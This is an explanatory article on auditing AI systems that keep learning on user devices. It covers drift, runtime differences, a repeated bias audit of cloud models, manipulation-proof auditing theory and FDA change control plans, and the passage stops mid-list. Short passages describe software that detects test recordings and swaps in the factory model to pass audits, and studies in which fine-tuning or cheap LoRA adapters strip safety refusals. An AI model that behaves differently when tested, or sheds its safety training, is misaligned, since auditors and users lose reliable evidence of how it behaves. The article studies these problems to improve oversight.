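# Auditing AI Systems That Keep Changing on Many Different Devices

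## How AI systems change on devices, and what an audit is

Many AI systems run on a device that the user carries, wears or keeps at home, rather than in a data centre. A phone transcribes speech with a model stored on it, and an insulin pump calculates a dose every five minutes. Most such systems change only when the maker sends an update. Some also adapt to their users, and each copy then develops separately from the others. *On-Device Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, defines this practice as adapting or training models on the hardware where they run, without relying on a continuous connection to central servers.

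A fleet is all the devices in use that run copies of one AI system. Auditing a fleet whose systems learn means finding out whether they meet some requirement, even though the maker may never have seen any of them in their current state. Researchers have published little on this problem as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from work on single parts of it, often with cloud models, small simulations or ordinary software.

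### The four parts of an audit

In an audit, an auditor measures a property of an object and compares it with a standard, on behalf of a party that relies on the result. The standard is the value that separates a pass from a fail. The relying party, such as a regulator or a hospital that buys the product, acts on the result without repeating the test. A benchmark score without a pass mark is a measurement, not an audit, because nobody can tell from it whether the system is good enough.

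A premarket review of a medical device covers more than most audits, but it needs the same four parts. One example is the US regulator's file on the iLet, a program that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes (FDA, 2023). The object was the dosing software. The main property was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. The maker measured it after 13 weeks in a trial that randomly assigned 440 adults and children to the iLet or to standard care. The legal standard was substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. Patients and the doctors who prescribe the device rely on the outcome.

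Auditors of a fixed program need to give little thought to what they are auditing, because the copy tested in the laboratory is identical to the copy sold. Once copies learn, "the system" can mean the copy at delivery, the model on one device at a given time, the whole fleet, or the procedure by which the devices change. If the copy at delivery passes an audit, that does not show that the others would pass.

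### How one copy changes

On-device adaptation is any change to a system's behaviour made on the device after delivery, by updating weights, adapters, stored memory or settings. Kanjo and Aslanov (2026), in *Node Learning*, write the process as an update rule:

θᵢ(t+1) = Uᵢ(θᵢ(t), Dᵢ, cᵢ)

The index i identifies the device, and t counts the updates. θᵢ(t) is the device's current state, which is everything in it that learning can change. Dᵢ is the data the device gathers from its own user and surroundings, and cᵢ is its context, which includes battery level, connection and sensor type. The update procedure, Uᵢ, adjusts the current state using this data and context to produce the next state.

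Each update starts from the output of the previous one, so a difference that arises on the first night can persist or grow on the second. The update procedure is also indexed by device, so two devices may differ in how they learn as well as in what they have learned from.

Kanjo and Aslanov also give a more specific version for models that learn by gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks:

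θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) − η ωᵢ(cᵢ(t)) ∇Fᵢ(θᵢ(t))

Fᵢ is the device's average error on its own data, and ∇Fᵢ is the slope of that error, which points towards the changes that would increase it fastest. The device steps in the opposite direction to reduce the error. η sets the basic size of the step and ωᵢ scales it by context, so a device with a nearly empty battery might take a very small step or none.

In Node Learning, every device keeps learning over time, with its own state and sometimes its own objective. Devices may pass adapters or other learned material to their neighbours when that helps, but no server has to combine the results. In federated learning, by contrast, devices train locally and a server merges their updates into one shared model. An auditor can test that shared model, but Node Learning need not produce one. The paper that proposes Node Learning is conceptual and leaves convergence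 proofs and thorough benchmarking to later work. It is useful here as a description of devices that learn separately, but it gives no evidence that large fleets of them exist.

The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump already on sale, uses a much simpler version of the rule. It stores a number called the Adaptive Rate, its baseline for automatic delivery. Omnipod says the software recalculates this number each time the user changes the Pod, the wearable part of the pump, and sets it at about half of the user's total daily insulin. A person who takes 50 units a day gets a baseline of about 25. According to Omnipod's guidance for clinicians, the daily total is a decaying weighted average in which the last four or five Pods count most. In this example, the rate is the state, the record of insulin delivered is the local data, and the weighted average is the procedure.

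Even this small rule makes the software's behaviour depend on the user's habits. Omnipod warns that inconsistent dosing for meals can cause the system to underestimate the user's daily total, and the baseline may then be too low for that person. Two people with the same needs could therefore have pumps that behave differently, even if neither pump is faulty.

### What can change

The most direct way to change a neural network is to change its weights, the numbers learned in training. Changing all of them takes a lot of memory and computation, so engineers often train an adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, describes this method, and each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes.

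A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. The system may use stored memory, such as notes on what the user asked for last week. A language model follows prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request, and a detector raises an alarm when its output crosses a threshold that someone can change. Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Position Paper*, therefore count memory, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and runtime configuration as parts of a deployed system's state, along with the model itself.

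The runtime is the software that executes the model on the chip. When the device is hot or short of power, the runtime may lower the numerical precision or stop the calculation early. The same model on the same device can then give different answers to the same input in the morning and in the afternoon.

Updates from the maker change the system being audited, although they are not on-device adaptation because they come from outside the device. They can also be incompatible with what a device has learned. Each of Apple's adapters, for example, fits a particular version of the base model, so developers must train a new adapter for every version they support. A device that had trained its own adapter would have the same problem after an update, and no developer would check the replacement.

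### Which products learn after sale

In 2026 most makers still train a model centrally, compress it to fit the device and then leave it unchanged. Pittorino and Roveri call this workflow "optimize-then-freeze" and report that surveys of the field treat it as the default. They have no motive to exaggerate how common it is, since they argue that any AI system on a device should adapt. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence of training, compression and deployment.

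Apple's phone models follow this pattern. In June 2026 Apple presented two models that run on its devices. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple trained both on cloud processors and compressed them, and it says that it does not use customers' private data or interactions to train its foundation models. Developers train Apple's adapters on a Mac or a Linux machine from their own datasets. The phone only downloads the finished file, so these adapters involve no adaptation on the device. Smaller features on the same phone may still adjust to their user.

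Keyboards are the usual example of such a feature. *On-Device Learning* describes predictive typing as a mature use of local adaptation and names Google's Gboard, which relies on federated learning. The phones do some of the training, but the result is an improved shared model. The chapter's source for Gboard dates from 2018. The chapter also presents wearables that learn a person's physiological baseline and speakers that tune themselves to a voice as strong uses for local adaptation, but this is weaker evidence than a manufacturer's statement that a product on sale does these things.

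The record is clearer for medical devices, because regulators list the ones they admit to the market. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States had cleared or authorised over 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and that such devices are generally locked once on the market. Regulation explains much of this. *Who moved my scan?*, an article on early users of healthcare AI, reports that many makers switch off learning at deployment to avoid a second approval. European device law has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, and makers may freeze their models for that reason. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

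Insulin dosing is the main exception. The maker's summary in the FDA file says that the iLet's algorithms "autonomously and continually adapt" to each person, starting from body weight alone, and the FDA's announcement also describes an algorithm that learns over time. Fixed limits cap the software's doses at 11.5 units of background insulin an hour, 24 units for an announced meal and 3 units for an automatic correction based on a sensor reading. A reviewer could therefore know the largest dose that any copy might give without knowing what each copy had learned. The trial followed the software as it adapted to real patients, so it tested the learning procedure as well as the starting state. However, the trial lasted 13 weeks, while the summary describes "lifelong adaptive learning".

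The word "adaptive" often covers two practices, so counts of "adaptive" products need careful reading. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* separates systems that update their parameters continuously from those that change through periodic releases under the maker's control. A periodic release gives the auditor one new version to test, or one per configuration, while continuous learning on the device can produce as many versions as there are devices.

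Fleets in which each device retrains part of a neural network on its own, and perhaps shares what it learns with neighbouring devices, are still mostly at the research stage. Pittorino and Roveri's list of open challenges for the next decade includes guarantees on the risk of a system that changes during use.

### Differences within a fleet, and an invented example

The devices in a fleet are rarely alike, even before any learning. Wang and colleagues list boards for on-device AI that range from a Google board, which performs 4 trillion operations a second and draws 2 to 4 watts, to an Nvidia board that performs 21 trillion. The range within a single product is narrower, but the differences still matter. Apple, for example, offers its larger model only on its most capable chips. A configuration is one combination of hardware, operating system, runtime and base model, and a maker can usually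 count the configurations it has sold.

Devices also differ in ways that a sales record does not show. Some are online all day and others for an hour a week, so they receive updates at different times. Kanjo and Aslanov add that devices can have different objectives. For example, a roadside camera might estimate traffic flow while a nearby mobile device tracks pedestrians. Users also supply different data, which is enough to make two devices with the same configuration diverge over time. *On-Device Learning* concludes that testers therefore have no central point from which to measure performance.

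A hypothetical example is a wearable that detects falls and calls for help. Its maker has sold 100,000 of them in 20 configurations, the least common of which accounts for 2,000 devices. Every night each device retrains an adapter on the movements it recorded during the day, while the base model stays fixed. In the update rule, θᵢ is the adapter, Dᵢ is the day's movements, and cᵢ includes whether the device is on its charger. Over a year the fleet can produce 36.5 million versions of the adapter.

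A device fails the audit if it misses more than 10% of the falls in a fixed set of recordings. If the set held 200 falls, a device would fail if it missed 21 or more. Using the same recordings each time makes results comparable between devices and between nights. But the recordings come from other people, so an adapter fitted to one wearer's walk might do worse on them and better on its wearer, or better on them and worse on its wearer. The test also ignores false alarms, so a device that called for help at every step would pass.

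A pass mark for one device does not set how many devices in the fleet may fail. If 1% of the fleet failed, 1,000 wearers would have an unreliable detector. If the failures were spread evenly, they would affect one wearer in a hundred in every configuration. If they all fell in the smallest configuration, they would affect half of its wearers, but the failure rate for the whole fleet would still be 1%.

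### Whom the auditor has to trust

How much assurance a test gives depends on who controls the devices and what they want. Suppose first that the maker of the fall detectors cooperates and gives the auditor a full list of configurations, the update procedure and a way to reach the devices. The remaining obstacles are practical. Some devices are offline, testing drains batteries, and the recordings of a wearer's day are private.

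A maker that fears a recall has a reason to hide changes. It could steer the auditor towards devices that it knows to be good, or ship software that recognises the test recordings and loads the factory model while they play. The auditor therefore cannot rely on the maker's logs alone and needs evidence that the maker cannot easily forge. Such evidence could come, for instance, from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor designed so that the rest of the device cannot read or alter what is inside it.

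The user may also control the system. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security and safety in AI on local devices, distinguishes between the user, the provider that creates the model and the operator that runs the hardware, but notes that these roles can overlap. Users can retrain and host models themselves, and the wearer of a device may be the only person who maintains it. Such devices also have much weaker protection against tampering than central servers. A wearer who is tired of false alarms might raise the alarm threshold, block the nightly training or install different software, and even an honest maker might never find out. If someone runs an openly released model at home, there may be no maker to answer an auditor's questions.

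## Why a periodic central audit stops describing the fleet

A central audit can stop describing a fleet even if the maker is honest and no user tampers with a device. In a periodic central audit, the auditor or the maker tests one reference copy of the system in its own facilities at set intervals. Regulators sometimes set the interval. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI hiring tools they use, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that such a rule assumes the tool will behave much the same all year.

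A system can change after a central audit, so a result that was true in January may be false by June. The copies can also differ from one another on the day of the test, which makes the result wrong for some devices from the start. A fleet that learns has both problems. Testing more often can catch changes over time if the auditor tests what people use, but it cannot reveal how the laboratory's device differs from everyone else's.

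The temporal validity of an audit result is the period for which it accurately describes the system it names. Facchini stresses that this is a property of the result, not of the system. It therefore depends on what the result names. If the certificate for the fall detector in the earlier example names the copy stored in the laboratory, it will stay true for as long as nobody changes that copy. A certificate for a learning fleet, such as the detectors that people wear, has no single expiry date, because it may stop being true of one detector after the first night of training and stay true of another for years.

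### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini followed one audit over 13 months. The audit tested cloud models running on their providers' servers, not devices that learn. Each model received a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then had to answer whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini submitted each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls for each model and pitch.

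The first wave, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, a year later, covered six. The third, in October 2026, tested six models on six different pitches and brought the total to 248,400 calls. The audit mainly measured the extra money that founders with an elite education received. Facchini chose this premium because it was large enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair. The premium is reported as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

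By the second wave, three of the four original models were no longer available in the way Facchini had first reached them.

| Model first audited | d in September 2025 | What became of it | Successor | Successor's d in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | OpenAI still offered it, but later set its shutdown for January 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | Google shut it down in June 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 |
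| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | Its host, Together AI, removed it from the service that Facchini had used in May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 |

GPT-4.1 kept the same name, which includes a date to mark it as a fixed version, but its premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year. That narrowed the gap between the two groups of founders from about 17,000 euros to about 13,000. Five weeks later the premium was 0.38, a much smaller change.

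The strength of the evidence for this drop depends on the unit of analysis. The drop is statistically significant if every answer counts as a separate observation (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But the answers involve only 36 founder names, and the drop is not significant when the analysis accounts for that (p = 0.585 after the same correction). A joint test of all nine effects, which also include gender, origin and the university's country, is still significant under the stricter analysis (p = 0.005). The results therefore support a change in the overall pattern better than a change in any single effect.

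Facchini did not identify the cause. The prompts in the two waves were byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a change in the question. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but there is no record of such a change to GPT-4.1 during that period. OpenAI could also have replaced the model without notice, and the outputs alone are not enough to determine which happened. Facchini uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider runs the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of a model. In a documented case of product drift, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026. Google disclosed the change in a changelog, but it could not be detected from the model's answers.

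When a model is no longer available, customers often move to the provider's successor, which the old audit does not describe either. All four successors differed from their predecessors when Facchini tested the nine effects together. The old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. Its successor widened the gap in funding decisions to 33 points but narrowed the gap in amounts to about 9,000 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. However, three of the four comparisons span a year, so they mix the effect of a new model with any effect of time.

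The direction of the premium was more stable than its size. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In the October wave, Facchini found a positive premium in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch after correcting for the number of tests. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Evidence that expires before the bias does

Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring, which starts from two questions. The first is whether the audited property belongs to a single model or to a class of models. For example, a bias belongs to the class if many models share it because they learned from similar data. The second question is whether the organisation that must answer for the system also controls when it changes.

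If a bias is common to a class of models, it can persist when a provider replaces one model with another, but the audit of the old model no longer applies. The provider decides when this happens, and the customer then has to defend a model it does not control with evidence about one that may no longer exist. Customers may also get little warning. Providers' stated notice periods range from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice although its own policy promised six.

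The study supports this theory but does not fully test it. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two waves, and the experiments cover only one task and one of the four combinations that the two questions produce. One person coded the providers' documents, with help from a language model.

Facchini's theory, as it stands, does not cover devices that learn. It excludes models that an organisation holds and runs itself, because the organisation decides when they change. In a learning fleet the model is on the device, but nobody decides on each change, because it follows from the user's data. The argument about expiry still applies, and the auditor has even less information about when models change. A cloud provider that replaces a model usually records the date in its documentation, whereas a hundred thousand fall detectors that retrain every night have no common date of change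 to announce.

### The same model on different phones

Devices can also give different answers before any of them has learned anything. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) put five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and a single image classifier with fixed weights labelled all the photos. For 14 to 17% of the pictures, the classifier labelled the photo from at least one phone correctly and the photo from another incorrectly.

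Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, hardly reflected this. It was between 59% and 64% on all five phones. Two phones can have the same accuracy and still disagree often, because they may be right about different pictures. Suppose one phone is right about pictures 1 to 60 out of 100, and another about pictures 11 to 70. Both score 60%, but they disagree about 20 pictures. Likewise, two configurations of the fall detector could each miss 10% of falls, and so pass, while missing different kinds of fall.

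Most of the disagreement came from what happens to a photo before it reaches the model. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photos in four file formats, the classifier labeled about 10% of them correctly in some formats and incorrectly in others. The share was 14% when they processed the raw photos with two different desktop programs, which stood in for the phones' own image processors. The chips and operating systems mattered very little. In a separate test, five phones ran the classifier on identical image files, and only 0.64% of the images got both right and wrong labels. This disagreement came from the way phones decode one common file format, and it disappeared with another format.

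An auditor who loaded a fixed set of image files onto each phone would have missed nearly all of the problem, because the files bypass the camera. Recordings of falls would also bypass a wearable's motion sensor. The experiment is six years old and used a small image classifier, so its percentages may not hold for current phones. But phones still process a picture before any model receives it.

More recent work has found differences in the software that runs the model. To fit a language model on a phone, engineers usually store its weights at lower precision, for example in about 4 bits each instead of 16. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) exported the same weights to the 4-bit formats of two programs that run models on phones, llama.cpp and MNN. They then tested how well the models sorted users' requests into 151 categories. They measured this with macro-F1, a score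 from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and mistaken answers and counts every category equally.

A 360-million-parameter model trained for the task scored 0.767 in llama.cpp's format and 0.659 in MNN's default format. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with no special training dropped from 0.538 to 0.351 between the same formats. Both formats are labelled "4-bit", but MNN's default rounds the weights more coarsely, while llama.cpp's keeps the most sensitive layers at 6 bits. However, one of the trained models lost only 0.014, which is within the test's noise, and a finer MNN format removed most of the gaps.

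Li and colleagues compared formats rather than phones, but the phone can determine the format. MNN was the faster program for 4-bit models on three of their four phones, so a maker that chose the faster program for each phone would ship both formats. It might even ship different models. For a task of finding names and similar items in text, the researchers looked for the most accurate model that could answer within one second. That model had 800 million parameters and scored 0.835 on a OnePlus 15, 360 million and 0.744 on a Galaxy S23, and 135 million and 0.719 on an older OnePlus. No model was fast enough on the cheapest phone. If an app used the best model for each phone, an audit on the newest phone would describe only what its owners receive.

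Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated the effect of the software more strictly by changing only the program that ran the model and keeping the weights, numerical precision, hardware and prompts the same. In the worst case, a model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. One model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests, varied by 8.9 percentage points.

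Two default settings explain much of the largest gap. One program added an extra marker at the start of each prompt and penalised repeated words, which damages long chains of reasoning. An auditor who knew about these settings could correct for them. Smaller differences remained after that correction because the programs round and add numbers in different ways. Pape and colleagues tested models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on server processors, so their figures do not measure how much phones vary. For several models, scores on the mathematics problems differed by less than half a point.

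A maker could reduce these differences by keeping every device on the same software. Wingarz and colleagues note that this is hard because consistent updates have to reach many kinds of hardware, and several organisations may share responsibility for the models.

### What further training can undo

Devices that learn become less alike, and their training can also erase behaviour that the maker built in deliberately. The best evidence concerns the safety training of language models, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, can weaken those refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

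*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to obtain harmful answers from two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, on sentences labelled by sentiment and on computer code. The attempts succeeded even more often when the training data also included harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar loss of safety in models that take sound as input, although its extent depends on the design of the audio encoder. A voice assistant that trained on its owner's speech would be undergoing comparable fine-tuning.

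Keeping the main weights fixed, as the fall detectors do, offers no protection by itself. The paper on audio models cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA, a common type of adapter, to remove a model's safety training for less than $200. They did this on purpose, and ordinary use would have a weaker effect, but the result shows that an adapter can override behavior trained into the fixed weights.

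*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects some of the reasons researchers have proposed for why safety training is so fragile. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or on a small share of the weights, so a modest change is enough to disturb it. A model also learns from far more text in its original training than in its safety training, and further training may let the older behaviour return. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety behaviour as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task becomes worse at old ones. The same weights serve both tasks, and nothing in the new data trains the network to keep the old skill.

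A fall detector that trains each night on its wearer's movements could forget how to recognise a fall. Few people fall on a given day, so the training data would consist almost entirely of walking, sitting and lying down. Unless the maker mixed in stored examples of falls, the detector might get better at ignoring its wearer's harmless movements and worse at detecting falls.

This is an inference from laboratory work on much larger models, and none of these studies followed a fleet in use. A small update every night might do less damage than one long round of fine-tuning, or the damage might accumulate. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a model that keeps learning could drift into unsafe behaviour by accidentally unlearning its safety training. They present this as a future risk because makers keep most current language models static, partly to avoid forgetting.

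### How quickly a certificate could go out of date

A small calculation shows how slow changes could add up. Suppose that each week 0.5% of the fall detectors that still behave as audited stop doing so, and that none of them returns. Of the 100,000 devices, 500 leave in the first week. In the second week 0.5% of the remaining 99,500 leave, which is about 498. After t weeks the share that has left is approximately:

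1 − e^(−0.005t)

After a full year, t is 52 and the exponent is −0.26, so the share is about 23%. Nearly 23,000 people would then be wearing a detector that the audit no longer describes, although the certificate would not have changed. Averaged over the year, the share would be about 12%.

The weekly rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1% a week, about 5% of the devices would have left after a year, and at 2% about 65%. If 2% of the devices that had left came back each week, perhaps because their owners reset them, the share that had left after a year at the original rate would be about 15% instead of 23%. Devices might also leave together, since an update that clashed with one configuration's adapters could affect all 2,000 of its devices in a single night.

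A device that no longer behaves as it did when audited has not necessarily failed, and may even suit its wearer better. The audit no longer provides evidence about the 23% of devices that have changed this much, and an unknown share of them would fail a new test. The 23% figure also depends on how large a change the auditor ignores. If any difference in output counted, most of the fleet might count as changed on the first night.

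### Why more frequent central audits do not help

For a cloud model, an auditor can deal with much of the problem by testing more often. The auditor sends requests to the same service that customers use, so a monthly test of GPT-4.1 might have shown roughly when its behaviour changed. Facchini also recommends new audits whenever a provider changes a model. Both methods work because the auditor can reach the model that people are using.

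In the fall-detector example, the auditor tests a copy that nobody wears. That copy has not trained on anyone's movements, so it will give the same results in December as in January. A weekly test would produce 52 passes in a year, while the share of devices that had left would still climb to 23%. The extra tests would make the auditor more certain about the stored copy but provide no information about the devices in use. They might do harm if a regulator took the passes as evidence about the fleet.

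The auditor could let the reference copy learn as well, for instance by having a volunteer wear it, but it would then be one more detector with its own history. If it passed after six months, that would show that the update procedure can produce an acceptable result for one person, but not what happens to someone who uses a wheelchair or leaves the device in a drawer for half the week.

Testing the factory model on all 20 configurations would be more useful because it would expose differences caused by hardware and software, but it would still miss everything the devices learn later. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that audits of AI systems in general should continue after release, because no test beforehand can fully anticipate how a system will behave once its data, users and surroundings change. Their position paper does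 not measure how often such changes invalidate an audit.

### What a central audit can still establish

Central audits still have value. Vadlamani and colleagues accept that tests before release find certain kinds of failure, and a fault in the factory model reaches every customer. If the base model cannot recognise someone sliding slowly off a chair, all 100,000 detectors start with that weakness. A laboratory can find it before any device goes on sale, whereas an audit of the fleet would find it only after people had begun to rely on the product.

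A central audit can also check the parts that learning cannot change, such as the iLet's dose limits. For each software version, a reviewer can test the code that enforces these limits once, and the result stays valid as long as that code stays the same and works as intended on the device.

Average performance may also be more stable than individual answers. The phones in the 2020 experiment often disagreed about particular pictures, but their accuracies were within five percentage points of each other. If the pass mark had been 50%, auditing any one phone would have given the right verdict for the other four.

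Facchini's results give the strongest reason to think that some central findings last. A regulator who concluded in September 2025 that these language models favoured founders from elite universities would still have been right a year later, even though most of the original models were gone. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence does not depend on any one of them. A maker of learning devices could similarly train many copies on different people's data and test them. If they all shared a weakness, the devices in use would probably have it too.

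This works less well for properties that training can remove, as the experiments on refusals show. The models in Facchini's study were all trained centrally, so their shared premium does not show that a trait would survive a year of learning on separate devices. An audit also usually has to decide whether a property exceeds a limit, which depends on its size as well as its direction. If a regulator had allowed a premium of up to 0.40, GPT-4.1 would have failed in September 2025 with 0.47 and passed a year later with 0.37, although it favoured the same founders both times.

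## Deciding which changes need a new audit

A system can change many times while its audit result stays true, and then a single change can make the result false. Auditing on a fixed schedule doesn't account for this. The fall detectors produce too many adapters for anyone to approve one by one, and most may be harmless. Instead, the maker could describe a range of changes in advance for an auditor or regulator to approve. Changes within that range, called permitted changes, would need no new approval, and only a change outside it would lead to a new audit.

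The hard part is deciding how wide a range of changes to allow without a new audit. The range must be wide enough for the devices to learn something useful, but narrow enough that the original audit still provides good evidence about the changed devices. Theorists have studied this problem for single models that give yes-or-no answers, using proofs and small datasets. Regulators have written rules for medical devices and other high-risk products.

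### Holding a model to its audited answers

A strict rule would require an updated model to repeat every decision the old model made in the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out what an auditor can guarantee under such a rule. In the paper, a company such as a lender holds a model, and the auditor can only send it cases and read its decisions. The auditor wants to estimate a property of the model, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the company may switch to a more profitable model, but the new model must make the same decisions on the audited cases because the auditor can send them again.

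Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever of these models the lender switches to:

|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h′ in H that agrees with h on S

Here h is the audited model and S is the set of questions. The auditor knows H, the class of models the lender might use. μ is the property, μ̂ is the auditor's estimate of it, and ε is the largest acceptable error.

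A random sample can give an accurate estimate without being manipulation-proof. Suppose one group has 200 applicants and the auditor asks about 100 of them, chosen at random. The lender approves 50 of those 100, so the auditor estimates an approval rate of 50%, which is probably close to the truth. If the lender's models are flexible enough to treat every applicant separately, the lender can change them after the audit to approve all of the other 100 applicants or none of them. The group's real approval rate could then be anywhere from 25% to 75% without any change to the audited answers.

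An auditor who knows that the lender uses a simple kind of model can do much better. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above some cutoff between 0 and 1,000. The auditor asks about an applicant with a score of 500, then one with 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. After ten questions, the auditor knows the cutoff to within about one point. If the lender later changes the cutoff and it would still give the same ten answers, the new cutoff must be almost the same as the old one, and so must the approval rates.

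But the lender can now hardly change its model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, make this objection to manipulation-proof auditing in general. To guarantee the estimate, the auditor asks enough questions to roughly reconstruct the model, and a company that must keep all those answers the same can make almost no useful updates.

The rule would also block improvements to a fall detector. If the audited version missed 12 of the 200 recorded falls, every later version would have to miss the same 12, so an adapter that learned to detect one of them would break the rule.

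With very flexible models, the rule instead permits too much. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a class of models can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions works better than random sampling. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about the others. The difference in approval rates can range from −1 to +1, a span of 2. If the auditor has asked about a tenth of each group, the lender can still move the difference across a span of 2 − (0.1 + 0.1), or 1.8.

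Godinot and colleagues also compared four kinds of model on three datasets covering students' exam results, repeat offending and income. They tried 500 combinations of model and settings, and let the auditor query each model on 10% of the dataset. The better a class of models could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (simple neural networks) left very little room. On the income data, the most flexible models, which use decision trees, left nearly as much as possible.

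These figures describe how far a company could deliberately change a model. A fall detector changes because of what its wearer does, so it would probably change much less than in this worst case. Still, the results suggest that a manufacturer could make an audit more informative by limiting what its devices can learn, for example by using a very small adapter, although none of the experiments tested adapters.

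### Updates that preserve the audited property

Ajarra and Basu propose a looser rule that lets a company change any of its model's answers as long as the audited property stays nearly the same. For example, a lender whose approval rates differ by 5 percentage points between two groups could replace its whole scoring method if the difference remained close to 5 points.

In Ajarra and Basu's procedure, the company gives the auditor a sample of cases with the current model's decisions and declares the class of models it wants to move to, such as neural networks instead of linear models. The auditor estimates the property from the sample and searches the new class for models with the same value. Ajarra and Basu call the set of all such models the prospect class. The auditor has to find only one member of this set in a weak audit, but every member in a strong audit. Infinite classes can't be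 listed in full, so they draw models at random and estimate what share of the new class preserves the property.

The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how flexible the new class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a class can produce every combination of yes and no. Straight lines that divide points on a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen.

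Ajarra and Basu replace this measure with the SP dimension. SP stands for statistical parity, the size of the gap between two groups' approval rates. The SP dimension counts combinations of answers as one if they amount to the same pattern of discrimination. For the three points on the plane, Ajarra and Basu reduce the eight combinations to five. The dimension is the base-2 logarithm of that count, so it is about 2.3 instead of 3.

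Their main result is a minimum for the number of decisions, m, in a weak audit:

m ≥ c · SP(F) / ε²

F is the new class of models, ε is the tolerance and c is a constant. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the minimum. Ajarra and Basu also describe a method that needs roughly the minimum number of decisions multiplied by a logarithmic factor. It needs more if the groups are unequal, and their upper bound is 2.8 times as high when one group supplies only 10% of the sample as for an even split. If the SP dimension is infinite, no auditor can give this kind of guarantee.

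The auditor could also try to learn the model by training a copy to predict its decisions, and then measure the copy. The number of decisions this takes grows with the VC dimension divided by ε². Since the SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, auditing is easier than learning when many combinations of answers discriminate in the same way. The advantage is modest, because the dimension falls by less than a quarter in the straight-line example, and a tighter tolerance increases the number of decisions needed for both tasks at the same rate. For finite classes of models, Ajarra and Basu's bound is higher for auditing than for learning.

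Ajarra and Basu tested the method on two small public datasets, one on repeat offending and one on students' performance. The original model was a logistic regression, a type of linear model, and the updates replaced it with a neural network or a random forest. They state that the error in the estimated gap stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their summary for 1,000 decisions gives errors of 0.023 on the offending data and 0.008 on the student data.

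The looser rule suits devices that learn, because it lets an adapter change individual answers. But it protects only the property the auditor chose. A fall detector could keep its miss rate at 6% while its false alarms doubled, and the update would still qualify. The theory covers only one announced update to one model, and Ajarra and Basu leave repeated interaction between auditor and company to later work.

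### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation already has a form of advance approval, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what makers of AI-enabled devices should put in one. The guidance is not binding, and it replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

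- The description of modifications lists the changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.
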